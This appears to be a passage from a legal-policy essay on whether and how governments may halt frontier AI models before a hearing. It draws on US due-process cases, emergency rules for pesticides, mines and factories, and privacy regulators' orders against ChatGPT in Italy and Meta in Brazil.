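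In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the power to halt mining before a hearing. It found the statute's description of the danger specific enough to control inspectors and reduce mistakes. The mine operator could also ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine, and the operator could seek a formal hearing and then go to court. The trial judge had wanted officials to answer requests for temporary relief within 24 hours, but the Court found that the operators had not shown that five days was unreasonable or that officials could act faster.

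The Court treated the three failed orders as evidence that the appeals worked. That reasoning is little comfort to a company that officials halt by mistake, because its successful appeal then counts in favor of the system that harmed it. The Court said that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result, but that three reversals fell far short of one. A frontier AI developer would find such a pattern hard to prove, because there are so few developers that three bad orders might be all the orders the government had ever issued.

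Bank officers can wait much longer for a hearing than mine operators. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him the next month without a hearing. The original 1966 law gave suspended bankers no right to a hearing, either before or after the suspension. Congress added a right to a hearing after suspension in 1978, when a court had ruled that the Constitution required one. The FDIC had 30 days from the banker's request to hold the hearing and another 60 to decide.

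The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this timetable in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). It said that whether a delay is too long depends on how much it hurts the person, why the government needs the time and how likely it is that the first decision was wrong. A mistake was unlikely here because the grand jury, which was independent of the agency, had already found probable cause of a crime. The Court also thought that too much haste might hurt Mallen, since an agency still in doubt after a rushed hearing would probably keep the suspension in place. It did not accept that he had an automatic right to call witnesses, so a later hearing may consist largely of documents and argument.

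However, ninety days could be a large part of a frontier model's commercial life. A judge who asked the same questions about an AI halt might therefore want a much earlier decision, especially if no independent body had reviewed the evidence first.

### When there was time to wait

Police found drugs in James Daniel Good's home in Hawaii, and he pleaded guilty to a drug offence. Four and a half years after the search, the federal government moved to take his house and land. A judge authorised the seizure after hearing only the government's side, as Annenberg Classroom's *Prior Notice And A Hearing Are Required* explains.

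In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Good should have had notice and a hearing before the government seized his property. They applied the *Mathews* balance and said the government may postpone these steps only in extraordinary situations. After more than four years there was no urgency, and the land could not be moved. The government could also have prevented a sale or further crimes by milder means.

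In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), however, the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that states may seize a car immediately if the owner could otherwise remove, destroy or hide it before a forfeiture hearing. The owner is entitled to a timely hearing on whether the state may keep the car permanently, but not to a separate, earlier hearing on who should have it in the meantime. A data centre, like Good's house, cannot easily be moved or hidden, but model weights are more like the car because a developer can copy them to another server. If judges extended *Culley* beyond forfeiture, a halted developer might have no constitutional right to an interim hearing and would need Congress to provide one, as it did for mines.

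The Court has never put all these requirements into one checklist, and it weighs them against each other. But an order that takes effect before a hearing has a good chance of surviving if:

- an important public interest would be in danger during even a short hearing;
- the law describes the danger specifically enough to limit what officials can do;
- officials have at least probable cause, preferably from a source independent of them;
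- no milder measure would contain the danger until a hearing;
- the company gets a prompt later hearing and can then go to court.

*Ewing* doesn't fit this list well, because Nutrilite posed no urgent danger. But the Court has continued to cite the decision with approval, and the government could argue that a halt order is more like the Nutrilite seizures than the forfeiture of a house, because officials who stop a model want to protect the public rather than own the model. The developer would reply that this aim doesn't justify skipping a hearing when there is time to hold one.

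### Two invented orders

Suppose Congress has passed a law that allows emergency halts, and criminals are using a deployed model to attack hospital networks. The developer's logs show the model sending the commands, and government technicians have matched the logs to the hospitals' records. The developer has blocked the accounts involved, but the attackers keep opening new ones. An official orders the company to shut down the model's API for seven days and schedules a hearing for the third day.

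A court would probably uphold this order because the attack is already under way, two separate sets of records support the government's account, and the company can contest the order within days. The order's weakest point is its breadth. If the developer could end the attack by disabling one tool or checking new customers' identities, closing the service to everyone would resemble shutting the Chicago warehouse over 47 barrels of poultry.

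Now suppose a different developer's training run has eight weeks left. Government researchers have tested its checkpoints and seen the scores rise. They forecast that the finished model will be able to carry out such attacks without human help. No checkpoint has done so yet. An official orders the company to stop the run immediately.

A forecast can still count as evidence. Mine inspectors also act on predictions, since their power would be useless if they had to wait for a dam to break. But an inspector assesses a dam that already exists, while the official here has to predict that a capability will appear and then that somebody will misuse the model, steal it or lose control of it. There is also time for a hearing. Officials could give the company a week to answer in writing, as Eldridge could, while the training continued. If they were worried about how the company might use the model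 in the meantime, they could forbid internal use and deployment but let the run continue.

The government would point out that the poultry would have kept for three months, yet the Court required no prior hearing, partly because somebody would have had to guard the barrels. A model's weights also need guarding, but stopping the training run does not remove that need, because the latest checkpoint remains on the company's servers. The government has a better argument under the *Mathews* balance, because a short halt to training is largely reversible.

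On these facts the order would probably fail, though no court has decided a similar case. The government would have a much stronger case if a current checkpoint could already carry out the attacks, or if the run would finish before a hearing could be held.

### Whether AI cases are different

A developer might object that the old cases involved simple facts and modest losses. An inspector can see and smell rotten poultry, but officials have to infer a model's danger from tests, and competent people disagree about what the tests show, as they did over Amazon's report on Fable. A mistaken halt could also cost a frontier developer vastly more than some barrels of poultry. If officials are more likely to be wrong and their mistakes are more expensive, the *Mathews* balance should tip towards hearing the developer first.

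The cases were less simple than this suggests. Nobody could see the drug in Barchi's horse, and the Nutrilite dispute was about whether a booklet would mislead its readers. In both cases, judges let officials act on contested evidence because a later hearing was supposed to resolve the dispute. A model that is expensive to halt may also be capable enough to do great damage before a hearing, and the *Mathews* balance takes account of both the financial loss and the danger.

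The objection is stronger for written evidence. The Court trusted the documents in disability cases because they were usually "routine, standard, and unbiased" reports by doctors who had examined the patient. Tests of frontier models are still far from routine, and the people who run them often work for the developer, a competitor or the government. Questioning those people in person is therefore more likely to uncover a mistake than it was in Eldridge's case. This is a good reason to hold the later hearing quickly and allow witnesses, or to require a finding from an independent assessor before the halt, much like the grand jury's in Mallen's case. It doesn't justify making officials wait during an attack. Even a quick hearing helps only if the company can see the evidence, which officials may want to keep secret.

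AI cases differ from these earlier ones most in what a company can recover after a mistaken order. The Chicago warehouse could sue the inspectors over its poultry, and Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won. No inspector could pay for a month of a frontier developer's lost business, and it is doubtful whether the government would have to. A developer that cannot count on compensation depends much more on getting a hearing within days.

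## Pesticides, mines and factories as models for an imminent danger power

The Constitution limits when the government can act before a hearing. Within those limits, Congress decides how soon a company gets its hearing and what officials must show before acting, and its rules vary by danger. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ban a pesticide immediately, and a mine inspector can clear a mine on the spot. An inspector who finds an equally deadly hazard in a factory can only recommend that the Labor Department ask a judge to stop the work.

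### The Dacthal order

On 6 August 2024, EPA suspended every registration of DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal. A registration is a licence to sell a pesticide, and to get one a company must show that the product's risks do not outweigh its benefits. The order took effect immediately and banned growers from using even what they had already bought. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate* calls it the agency's first emergency action of this type in almost 40 years.

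EPA wanted to protect the unborn children of women who sprayed DCPA, worked in treated fields or lived near them. Its order, printed in the Federal Register (2024), relied most heavily on one study of pregnant rats. A daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not harm the mothers' thyroids, but 1 milligram per kilogram disturbed their fetuses' thyroid hormones. EPA estimated that some people who handled DCPA were receiving up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram, more than double the dose that affected the rat fetuses. Fetuses need these hormones for brain development, and even a brief disturbance at the wrong moment can permanently lower a child's IQ or impair movement.

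EPA based its limit for people on the highest dose that had no effect on the fetal rats, 0.1 milligrams. It wanted human exposure to stay at least 100 times lower, allowing a factor of ten for differences between rats and humans and another ten for differences among humans. EPA examined 39 ways of handling the product, and 37 failed this test even with the best available protective equipment. Most kinds of field work still failed it more than 30 days after spraying, although the label let workers return after 12 hours.

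EPA therefore based its case against DCPA on a prediction from animal data and exposure estimates. It could hardly have waited for better proof, because the injuries might not be obvious at birth, and a doctor who found them later would be unlikely to connect them with a pesticide.

The emergency had also developed over many years. In 2013, according to EPA (2024), the agency ordered AMVAC, the only manufacturer, to supply more than 20 studies by January 2016. AMVAC submitted the crucial rat study in August 2022, four months after EPA had threatened to suspend the product over the missing data. EPA published its assessment of the danger to workers and bystanders in May 2023, then spent about a year discussing with AMVAC how to make the product safer.

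In August 2023, during those discussions, EPA suspended the concentrated form of DCPA that manufacturers use to make the finished product, but only because AMVAC had still not submitted other studies. EPA lifted the suspension in November, after AMVAC supplied them, and the company could resume selling a chemical that EPA already considered dangerous to unborn children.

This history makes it harder to argue that there was no time for a hearing. EPA assumed that a hearing on a temporary ban would take about four months, so it could have started one after the May 2023 assessment and finished that autumn. The U.S. Supreme Court counted a similar delay against the government in the case over its seizure of James Daniel Good's house. But the house did no further harm during the delay, whereas growers used DCPA all year round on some crops. Women who were pregnant in August 2024 needed protection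 regardless of how slow EPA had been.

AMVAC had voluntarily stopped selling the product in April 2024. EPA said growers still had stocks, it could not check or enforce the company's promise, and AMVAC could resume sales at any time. On 19 August, 13 days after the order, AMVAC asked EPA to cancel the remaining registrations, and EPA announced the final cancellation on 22 October. AMVAC's request made a hearing unnecessary, so no hearing tested whether the rat study was enough to justify an emergency ban.

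### Ordinary and emergency suspension

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act gives EPA three ways to take a pesticide off the market, each faster than the last. Cancellation is permanent, but the manufacturer can demand a full hearing first. In the Dacthal order, EPA assumed this would take at least 18 months.

An ordinary suspension is a temporary ban for that wait. To impose one, EPA must find an "imminent hazard", which the act defines as a situation where continued use during the cancellation proceedings would probably cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment. Harm is unreasonable if the risks exceed the benefits. The manufacturer can again demand a hearing first, and its product stays on sale in the meantime. If it doesn't ask for a hearing, the suspension takes effect and no court can review it, as the Justice Department explained in a U.S. Supreme Court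 brief.

An emergency suspension covers the four months or so that the hearing on an ordinary suspension would take. EPA can ban the product without warning if it finds both an imminent hazard and an emergency that leaves no time for that hearing. The manufacturer can then ask for an expedited hearing, limited to whether there is an imminent hazard, or go directly to a federal district court. The ban stays in force unless EPA or a court lifts it.

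An emergency suspension expires unless EPA gives notice within 90 days that it intends to cancel the registration. That notice only starts the longer cancellation process, and EPA does not have to prove anything by the deadline. If the manufacturer contests the cancellation but doesn't request the expedited hearing, the suspension can last until the cancellation case ends.

The act thus treats a danger as imminent if the harm is likely to occur before the government can finish its own procedure. Oddly, this lets a slower agency treat more dangers as emergencies. A harm that officials expect in a year is imminent if a hearing takes 18 months, but not if it takes two weeks. Congress could use the same test to constrain an AI agency by promising developers a hearing within ten days. Officials who wanted to skip the hearing would then have to show that serious harm was likely within those ten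 days.

### The five factors of *Dow v. Blum*

The pesticide law does not define "emergency", so a federal district judge in the Eastern District of Michigan had to define it in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum* (1979), the first case in which a manufacturer challenged an emergency suspension. On 28 February 1979, EPA had banned several uses of two related weedkillers, 2,4,5-T and Silvex, because it feared they caused miscarriages.

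The previous summer, nine women around Alsea, Oregon, had told EPA that spraying in nearby forests had caused their miscarriages. The agency sent their questionnaire answers to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, who all concluded that the cases did not show a causal link. EPA then commissioned researchers at Colorado State University to compare hospital records of miscarriages from 1972 to 1977 around Alsea and in an area of eastern Oregon. The Alsea area had a significantly higher rate, with a marked peak in June. Miscarriages also tended to rise two or three months after heavy spraying. The researchers warned that the correlation did not necessarily mean causation.

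EPA received the report a few weeks before the spraying season began in March. EPA also had animal studies showing that TCDD, a contaminant in both products, harmed the offspring of monkeys and rats at extremely low doses.

Judge James Harvey compared an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order, the short order with which a court prevents irreparable harm until it can hear both sides. In his definition, an emergency exists if serious harm is substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would realistically take. He listed five factors for deciding this:

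- the seriousness of the threatened harm;
- its immediacy;
- the probability that it will happen;
- the public benefits of continued use while the hearing takes place;
- the nature and extent of the information that officials had when they decided.

Harvey said that judges should apply these factors in the spirit of avoiding delay, because Congress had wanted dangerous pesticides off the market quickly. He did not say how much weight each factor should get.

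Dow argued that the Oregon study counted only miscarriages treated in hospital, and that doctors around Alsea might have sent more of their patients there. It also said that the study missed women from the comparison area who had gone to hospitals in Idaho, and that a single unusual month, June 1976, might explain the whole result. Harvey thought that some of these criticisms cast serious doubt on the study's conclusions. But Dow had no hard data to show that the conclusions were wrong, and the law allowed him to overturn the ban only for a clear error of judgment or a faulty procedure. He upheld the ban "with great reluctance" and said that he would not have ordered it himself on the same information.

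EPA had even less evidence against Silvex. It had no study of the herbicide's effects on pregnant women and assumed that Silvex would behave like 2,4,5-T, since the two were chemically similar and contained the same contaminant. It also expected people to switch to Silvex if it banned only 2,4,5-T. Harvey found "minimal evidence" and upheld this ban too. A court that deferred as much to an AI agency might let it halt a whole family of models because one had failed a test.

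Even this limited review took more than five weeks. Dow and the other plaintiffs sued on 6 March, and the next day Harvey refused to block the ban immediately. He heard evidence from 5 to 8 April and ruled on 12 April, six weeks after the ban began. If he had ruled for Dow, many foresters would already have lost much of the spring spraying season.

EPA sometimes loses such cases. In Environmental Law Reporter's *Love v. Thomas* (1987), a federal judge in Oregon found its emergency ban on another weedkiller, dinoseb, arbitrary and capricious. A federal appeals court also faulted EPA for having too little evidence about the economic effects, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024).

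That defeat probably explains why EPA wrote so much about vegetables in 2024. It estimated that growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue without DCPA. Broccoli growers who could hire hand weeders would pay about $40 more per acre. Shoppers would see almost no change in prices, because international trade sets them.

### Clearing a mine

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, a separate law from the surface mining statute in *Hodel*, gives inspectors an even stronger power. It defines an imminent danger as any condition or practice in a mine that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. The quotation is from the copy of the act kept by the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which hears appeals from mine operators.

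Under section 107(a), reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*, an inspector who finds such a danger must work out how far it extends and order everyone out of that area, except people the act exempts. The inspector must put the order in writing, sign it, and describe the danger and the area in detail. The order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has gone, unless the commission or a court overturns it first. The operator has 30 days to apply to the commission, which must promptly offer a hearing. Neither the commission nor a court may grant temporary relief while the case is pending.

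Mine operators can tolerate such a strict rule because they can often get the order lifted by fixing the danger. They can prop up a weak roof or ventilate a tunnel where gas has built up, then ask the inspector to look again. An AI developer might not know how to remove the danger, or the inspector might have no agreed way to check that it was gone. A ban on temporary relief would then be much harsher for the developer than for a mine operator.

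An inspector can order miners withdrawn without alleging that the operator violated a safety standard. FMSHRC reviewed one such order in a case about Utah Power & Light's Cottonwood Mine. Sending the miners out first does not protect the operator from an order either. Eastern, a coal company, argued otherwise in a 1974 appeal available on Justia, but the court held that the test was what would happen if normal mining continued before the danger was removed. EPA responded similarly when AMVAC paused sales, and an AI developer that voluntarily paused a model could expect the same response.

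Under Section 107(b), an inspector issues a notice instead of an order when a condition is not yet an imminent danger, existing technology cannot effectively remove it, and nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining will not make it one. The Labor Department then investigates, and the operator can present information. Anyone with an interest can ask for a public hearing before the department decides whether to order people out of the area.

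This second procedure would suit the hypothetical training run with eight weeks left if nobody knew how to keep the finished model from being dangerous. Officials could save the immediate order for a model that is already dangerous.

### Asking a judge to stop a factory

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers most other workplaces. Its section 13, which appears in OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, describes the harm in almost the same words as the mine law. The danger must be one that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone "immediately", or before the act's ordinary enforcement procedures can remove it. As with pesticides, the test depends partly on how long the legal process will take, whereas the mine law's test uses the time needed to fix the danger itself.

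That process can take years, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) shows. In June 1974 a maintenance worker at an appliance factory in Ohio fell to his death through a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. The Labor Department ordered the company to remove the hazard immediately and proposed a $600 penalty. The company contested both, and a contest can postpone the duty to make repairs. Nearly five years after the death, the commission that hears such cases upheld the order and gave the company six more months to comply.

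In an emergency, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must warn the workers and their employer and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. A federal district judge can then order the employer to remove the danger or keep people away from it. If the judge acts without giving the employer notice, the order lasts no more than five days. If the secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, workers who might get hurt can ask a judge to compel the secretary to do so.

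The judge may let a few people stay so that a plant with a continuous process can resume later without shutting down completely. An AI law could include a similar exception for engineers who save a training run's last checkpoint and keep it secure.

Congress considered giving the Labor Department its own shutdown power. The House version would have allowed orders lasting up to five days. The Senate version would have allowed 72 hours and required a more senior official to agree, and senators then added a requirement that the employer be told the reasons beforehand. A committee of both chambers dropped the idea. Opponents did not want officials to be able to damage a business severely without a judge's involvement, and they worried that the department would lose its neutrality in disputes between unions and employers.

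Representative Dominick Daniels, who had sponsored the House version, saw no documented basis for the fear of abuse but gave way. He thought the courts would be quick enough and predicted the department could get an order within "minutes rather than hours".

The U.S. Supreme Court later accepted that even this might sometimes be too slow. Less than two weeks after the death in Ohio, a foreman ordered two other maintenance workers onto an old section of the screen. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. The Court upheld a Labor Department rule that protects employees who refuse such work if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to get help from OSHA.

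### Agency orders and injunctions compared

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can grant a preliminary injunction, which usually lasts until the case ends, only after notice to the other side. Rule 65(b) allows a judge to issue a temporary restraining order without notice, but the government must give specific facts in a sworn statement. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, those facts must show immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can be heard. The government's lawyer must also describe any attempts to give notice and say why the judge should not require it.

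Such an order normally expires within 14 days, although the judge can extend it for good cause. The fuller hearing must take place "at the earliest possible time", according to the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*. The company can also ask the judge to lift the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge agrees. A private party seeking a restraining order has to put up money in case the order proves wrongful, but the federal government does not.

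An agency order is faster than a court order, though perhaps not by much. A judge can sign a restraining order on the day the government asks for it, and most of the work is collecting the facts and writing them down. In the Fable case, if a law had allowed government lawyers to seek an order, they could probably have given a judge a sworn statement in the time between Amazon's call and the Commerce Department's letter. They would have had to explain what the jailbreak did and why it required immediate action, an explanation the letter did not include. The case for an agency order is stronger when an attack is under way and a delay of a few hours matters.

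Who has to be convinced matters more than the few hours saved. A judge reviewing an order the agency issued itself may ask only whether the agency made a clear error, but an agency that needs an injunction has to persuade the judge that the danger justifies one. In *Dow v. Blum*, Judge Harvey said that he would not have banned the weedkillers on EPA's evidence, so if EPA had needed an injunction from him, foresters could probably have gone on spraying that spring. Whether that would have been a good result depends on whether the Oregon study was right, which Harvey did not claim to know.

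He also knew less about epidemiology than EPA's scientists did. A judge asked to stop an AI model may have a few hours to understand a jailbreak, with only the government's experts to explain it. An agency with its own testing staff can do better, at least if it lets them do the testing.

Federal judges are more independent than the Secretary of Commerce, because the president can dismiss the secretary, but not a judge, for refusing to stop an unpopular company's model. This independence protects companies least at the first stage, when the judge hears only the government's side and has little to test its account against.

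An agency order has an advantage over a court order when the evidence needs to stay secret. Court filings are usually public, and a sworn statement explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. A judge can seal the statement, but then the public and other developers learn almost as little as they would from a confidential agency letter.

The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency becomes so close to the companies it oversees that it hesitates to act against them. AI agencies may be prone to this because they depend on developers for early access to models and may also accept staff and computing power from them, as Anthropic offered over Fable. Requiring a judge's order doesn't help if a captured agency never asks for one. The workplace law addresses this by letting endangered workers go to court themselves, but that would be hard to copy for AI because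 a model's potential victims could include almost everybody.

State AI laws mostly follow the court model, with the attorney general bringing the suit. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, lets only the attorney general seek its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on lawsuits by the attorney general. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction as well as penalties. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would instead let a federal department issue the order itself.

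A lawsuit under S.B. 53 would also be a poor way to halt a dangerous model in an emergency, because the law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A developer could do all of this on time and still have a dangerous model, and the attorney general would then have no violation to take to court. The mine and factory laws avoid this gap by allowing action against a danger even when no rule has been broken.

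The Senate's rejected 1970 plan may suit AI better than either of the laws Congress passed for mines and factories. A senior official could halt a model for 72 hours by giving written reasons, after which the government would have to convince a judge to keep it offline. Officials could act within the hour during an attack, but they could not keep a model offline for 18 days without justifying the halt to someone independent.

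### The five factors applied to a frontier model

Suppose a developer released a model two months ago, and 100 million people now use it. University researchers find a jailbreak that makes the model coach people through laboratory work with dangerous viruses. In a trial with a harmless substitute, 12 of 40 untrained volunteers using the jailbroken model complete the main steps, compared with three of 40 who have only a search engine. If the model made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 50 trials. The developer is working on a better filter. Officials could hold a hearing within 14 days, but they want to halt the model now.

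The seriousness of the harm is the easiest factor to address, since an epidemic could kill a great many people, but it is also the easiest to exaggerate. EPA had a dose that disturbed hormones in fetal rats and an estimate of the dose that people received. The university's trial shows that the model helps with some of the steps, but it gives little evidence of how many people an attacker could infect.

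How immediate the harm is depends on when it begins. Someone who started today would probably need much longer than 14 days to make and release a virus, so an attack before the hearing is unlikely. But a person who gets the instructions today can keep them even if officials halt the model next week. EPA faced a similar delay, since a child's injury might become noticeable only years after the mother's exposure, and it treated the exposure as the urgent event. An AI law that treated a dangerous answer the same way would make nearly every serious jailbreak an emergency, while a law that counted only attacks would cover hardly any biological threats.

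Probability is much harder to estimate. EPA knew how growers used DCPA and could estimate how much of it reached their skin and lungs, but officials considering a halt order would need to know how many people would try to misuse the model. If one user in ten million would, there are ten attempts, and if each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is nearly 10%. If only one user in a billion would try, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Officials can't use a survey to learn which of these estimates, a hundredfold apart, is closer to the truth. Neither clearly meets Harvey's standard of a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm, although many people would think a 10% chance of an epidemic ample reason to act.

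The benefits of continued use can be partly measured. Harvey counted only what the public would lose during the hearing, so the relevant loss is how much worse off users would be with the next-best model for 14 days. Some would hardly notice, but a hospital that had built the model into its record system might struggle. The developer could document such cases quickly.

But if honest users can easily switch to another model, dangerous users may be able to as well. EPA dealt with this problem by banning Silvex along with 2,4,5-T. Following that example, officials might have to halt several companies' models because of a jailbreak in one, which would raise the cost. If they halted only the first model, the reduction in risk could be close to zero, as Anthropic argued about Fable. They would have to test the competing models to estimate either the risk or the benefit.

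A pesticide maker has to justify keeping its licence. Once EPA has made an initial case that the product is hazardous, the maker has to prove it safe, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*. A frontier developer has no licence to defend, so the government would have to prove its case unless Congress shifted the burden. Whichever side had the burden would often lose, because the probability of harm is so uncertain.

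The remaining issue is the quality of the information. A trial with 80 volunteers is about as suggestive as the Oregon study, with the advantage that random assignment can rule out many other explanations. A judge as deferential as Harvey might well accept it. But it is one trial by one laboratory, with a harmless substitute, and there is no official standard for how to run such a trial or what result counts as dangerous.

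The developer's logs could show how many people have tried the jailbreak and what they asked for, which would also help officials estimate the probability. EPA can order a manufacturer to produce missing data and can suspend its product if it refuses, but the agency still waited nine years for the rat study. US officials have no dedicated power to demand data from AI developers in this way, so they might have to decide on a halt without the logs.

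## Italy's order against ChatGPT and Brazil's order against Meta's AI training

Data protection authorities in Europe and Brazil can order a company to stop using personal data while they investigate, and two of them have used this power against well-known AI developers without a prior hearing. Italy's authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT in March 2023. Brazil's, the ANPD, stopped Meta from training AI on its users' posts in July 2024.

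### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The law covers almost anything a company does with information about identifiable people, including training a model on it. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority limit or ban such processing, temporarily or permanently.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and suffered a data breach on 20 March 2023. Ten days later the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as it received his decision. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, summarise his findings:

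- OpenAI did not tell users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with the data;
- it had no proper legal basis for training on that data;
- ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes inaccurate;
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13, so young children could receive unsuitable answers.

Stanzione relied on press coverage and a check by the Garante. This was little evidence, but most of these points didn't need much, since anyone who opened an account could see that there was no notice and no age check. The legal basis for training was a harder question, but the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, the Garante later faulted OpenAI for not proving that it had identified a legal basis before training began.

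The case for urgency was weaker. The Garante's rules normally leave such decisions to its four-member board. The president can act alone only if the matter is too urgent to wait for a meeting, and his order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. The translation in Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* shows that Stanzione, the president, declared the matter that urgent without explaining why the board could not meet first. ChatGPT had been available for four months by then.

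OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, since it could hardly run a chatbot there without processing their data. Blocking one country was much easier than sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. But the block did not remove the Italian data already used in training, and OpenAI continued to offer the model trained on that data everywhere else.

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, and its executives met the board by video on 5 April, six days after the order. The board ratified the order on 8 April and on 11 April set the terms for lifting it. OpenAI was therefore heard before the board confirmed its president's decision, but by the same authority that had accused it. For an independent review, OpenAI would have had to appeal to a court within 60 days.

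The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) contains nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by 30 April. The company had to publish a privacy notice, show it to Italian users, and give people ways to object to the use of their data and to have errors corrected or deleted. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on their consent or its own "legitimate interest" instead. It also had to ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

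None of this required OpenAI to retrain the model or make it accurate. The age check relied on whatever age the user typed in, so a ten-year-old could get past it by lying. This was a weak remedy if the danger to children was grave enough to justify acting immediately. The Garante seems to have used the emergency order mainly to make an unresponsive company comply with ordinary rules.

Italy's order against ChatGPT worked. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made its changes only because a regulator forced it to. The Garante suspended its order without revoking it, and kept the right to intervene again if OpenAI's measures fell short.

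### The fine that did not survive

The investigation continued for another year and a half. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for its original conduct and partly for failing to run the publicity campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign.

The Tribunale di Roma annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company established in only one European country answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. In February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment. The judge held that the Garante should then have sent the whole case to Ireland. The Garante had sent only the violations it considered ongoing,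 and argued that it kept jurisdiction over those that had ended.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, points out that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an office there. If so, a company can escape penalties for its launch by opening a European office before the authorities finish their work. The judge did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, so three years after the order no court had ruled on Stanzione's findings. In March 2026 the Garante had not decided whether to appeal.

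The ruling restricts emergency orders less than it restricts fines. Article 66 of the GDPR lets any affected authority bypass the one-stop-shop when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Such a measure applies only in that authority's country and lasts at most three months. The Garante could therefore still restrict ChatGPT in an emergency, but any further action would depend on Ireland's regulator or the authorities' joint European board.

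### Brazil stops Meta from using its users' posts

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its Brazilian privacy policy in 2024 so it could train generative AI on users' public posts and photographs. The consumer institute IDEC asked the ANPD to step in, according to Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site. On 2 July the ANPD suspended the new policy and ordered Meta to stop using personal data for this training or face a fine of 50,000 reais a day.

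The order covered people who had never joined a Meta service but might appear in other people's posts. BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* quotes the ANPD's finding of an "imminent risk of serious and irreparable or difficult-to-repair damage" to their fundamental rights. *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024), a statement supporting the order by the research group Data Privacy Brasil, quotes the vote of ANPD director Miriam Wimmer, who found "strong indications" of a breach. That standard sounds closer to probable cause than to proof that a breach was more likely than not, though it has no exact American equivalent.

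Meta had announced its plans in its own policy, so Wimmer did not have to predict them. The claim of irreparable harm is also more convincing here than it would have been in Italy. Once a model has been trained on photographs, the only reliable way to remove their influence from the weights is to train it again. A hearing after the training would have come too late for the people in the photographs, and the pause only delayed Meta. Meta called the decision a "setback for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians.

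Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July, eight days after issuing the order, the ANPD upheld it but gave Meta more time to certify compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. As in Italy, the authority that issued the order also reviewed it. The ANPD relied on Meta's own certification, since an outsider cannot easily tell which posts have been used in a training run.

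The measure ended on 30 August, after 59 days, when the ANPD approved a compliance plan. Meta promised to notify Facebook and Instagram users, explain the training more clearly and tell people how to object, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced suspension of preventive measures and approval of compliance plan*. Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024) reports that Meta began sending the notices on 3 September. Meta could then train on the posts of anyone who did not object.

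The daily fine of about $8,800 was too small to explain why Meta cooperated. Even 59 days of defiance would have cost it only about $520,000. With a large business in Brazil, Meta had better reasons to obey, such as staying on workable terms with its regulator. The order also disrupted Meta less than a full halt would have, because the company could keep training its models on other data.

### Later orders and quieter agreements

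The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. The Garante sent questions to the two companies behind the service on 28 January. They replied the next day that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, did not operate in Italy and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the Garante found that the website still worked for Italians who already had accounts, and it banned the companies from processing Italians' data with immediate effect.

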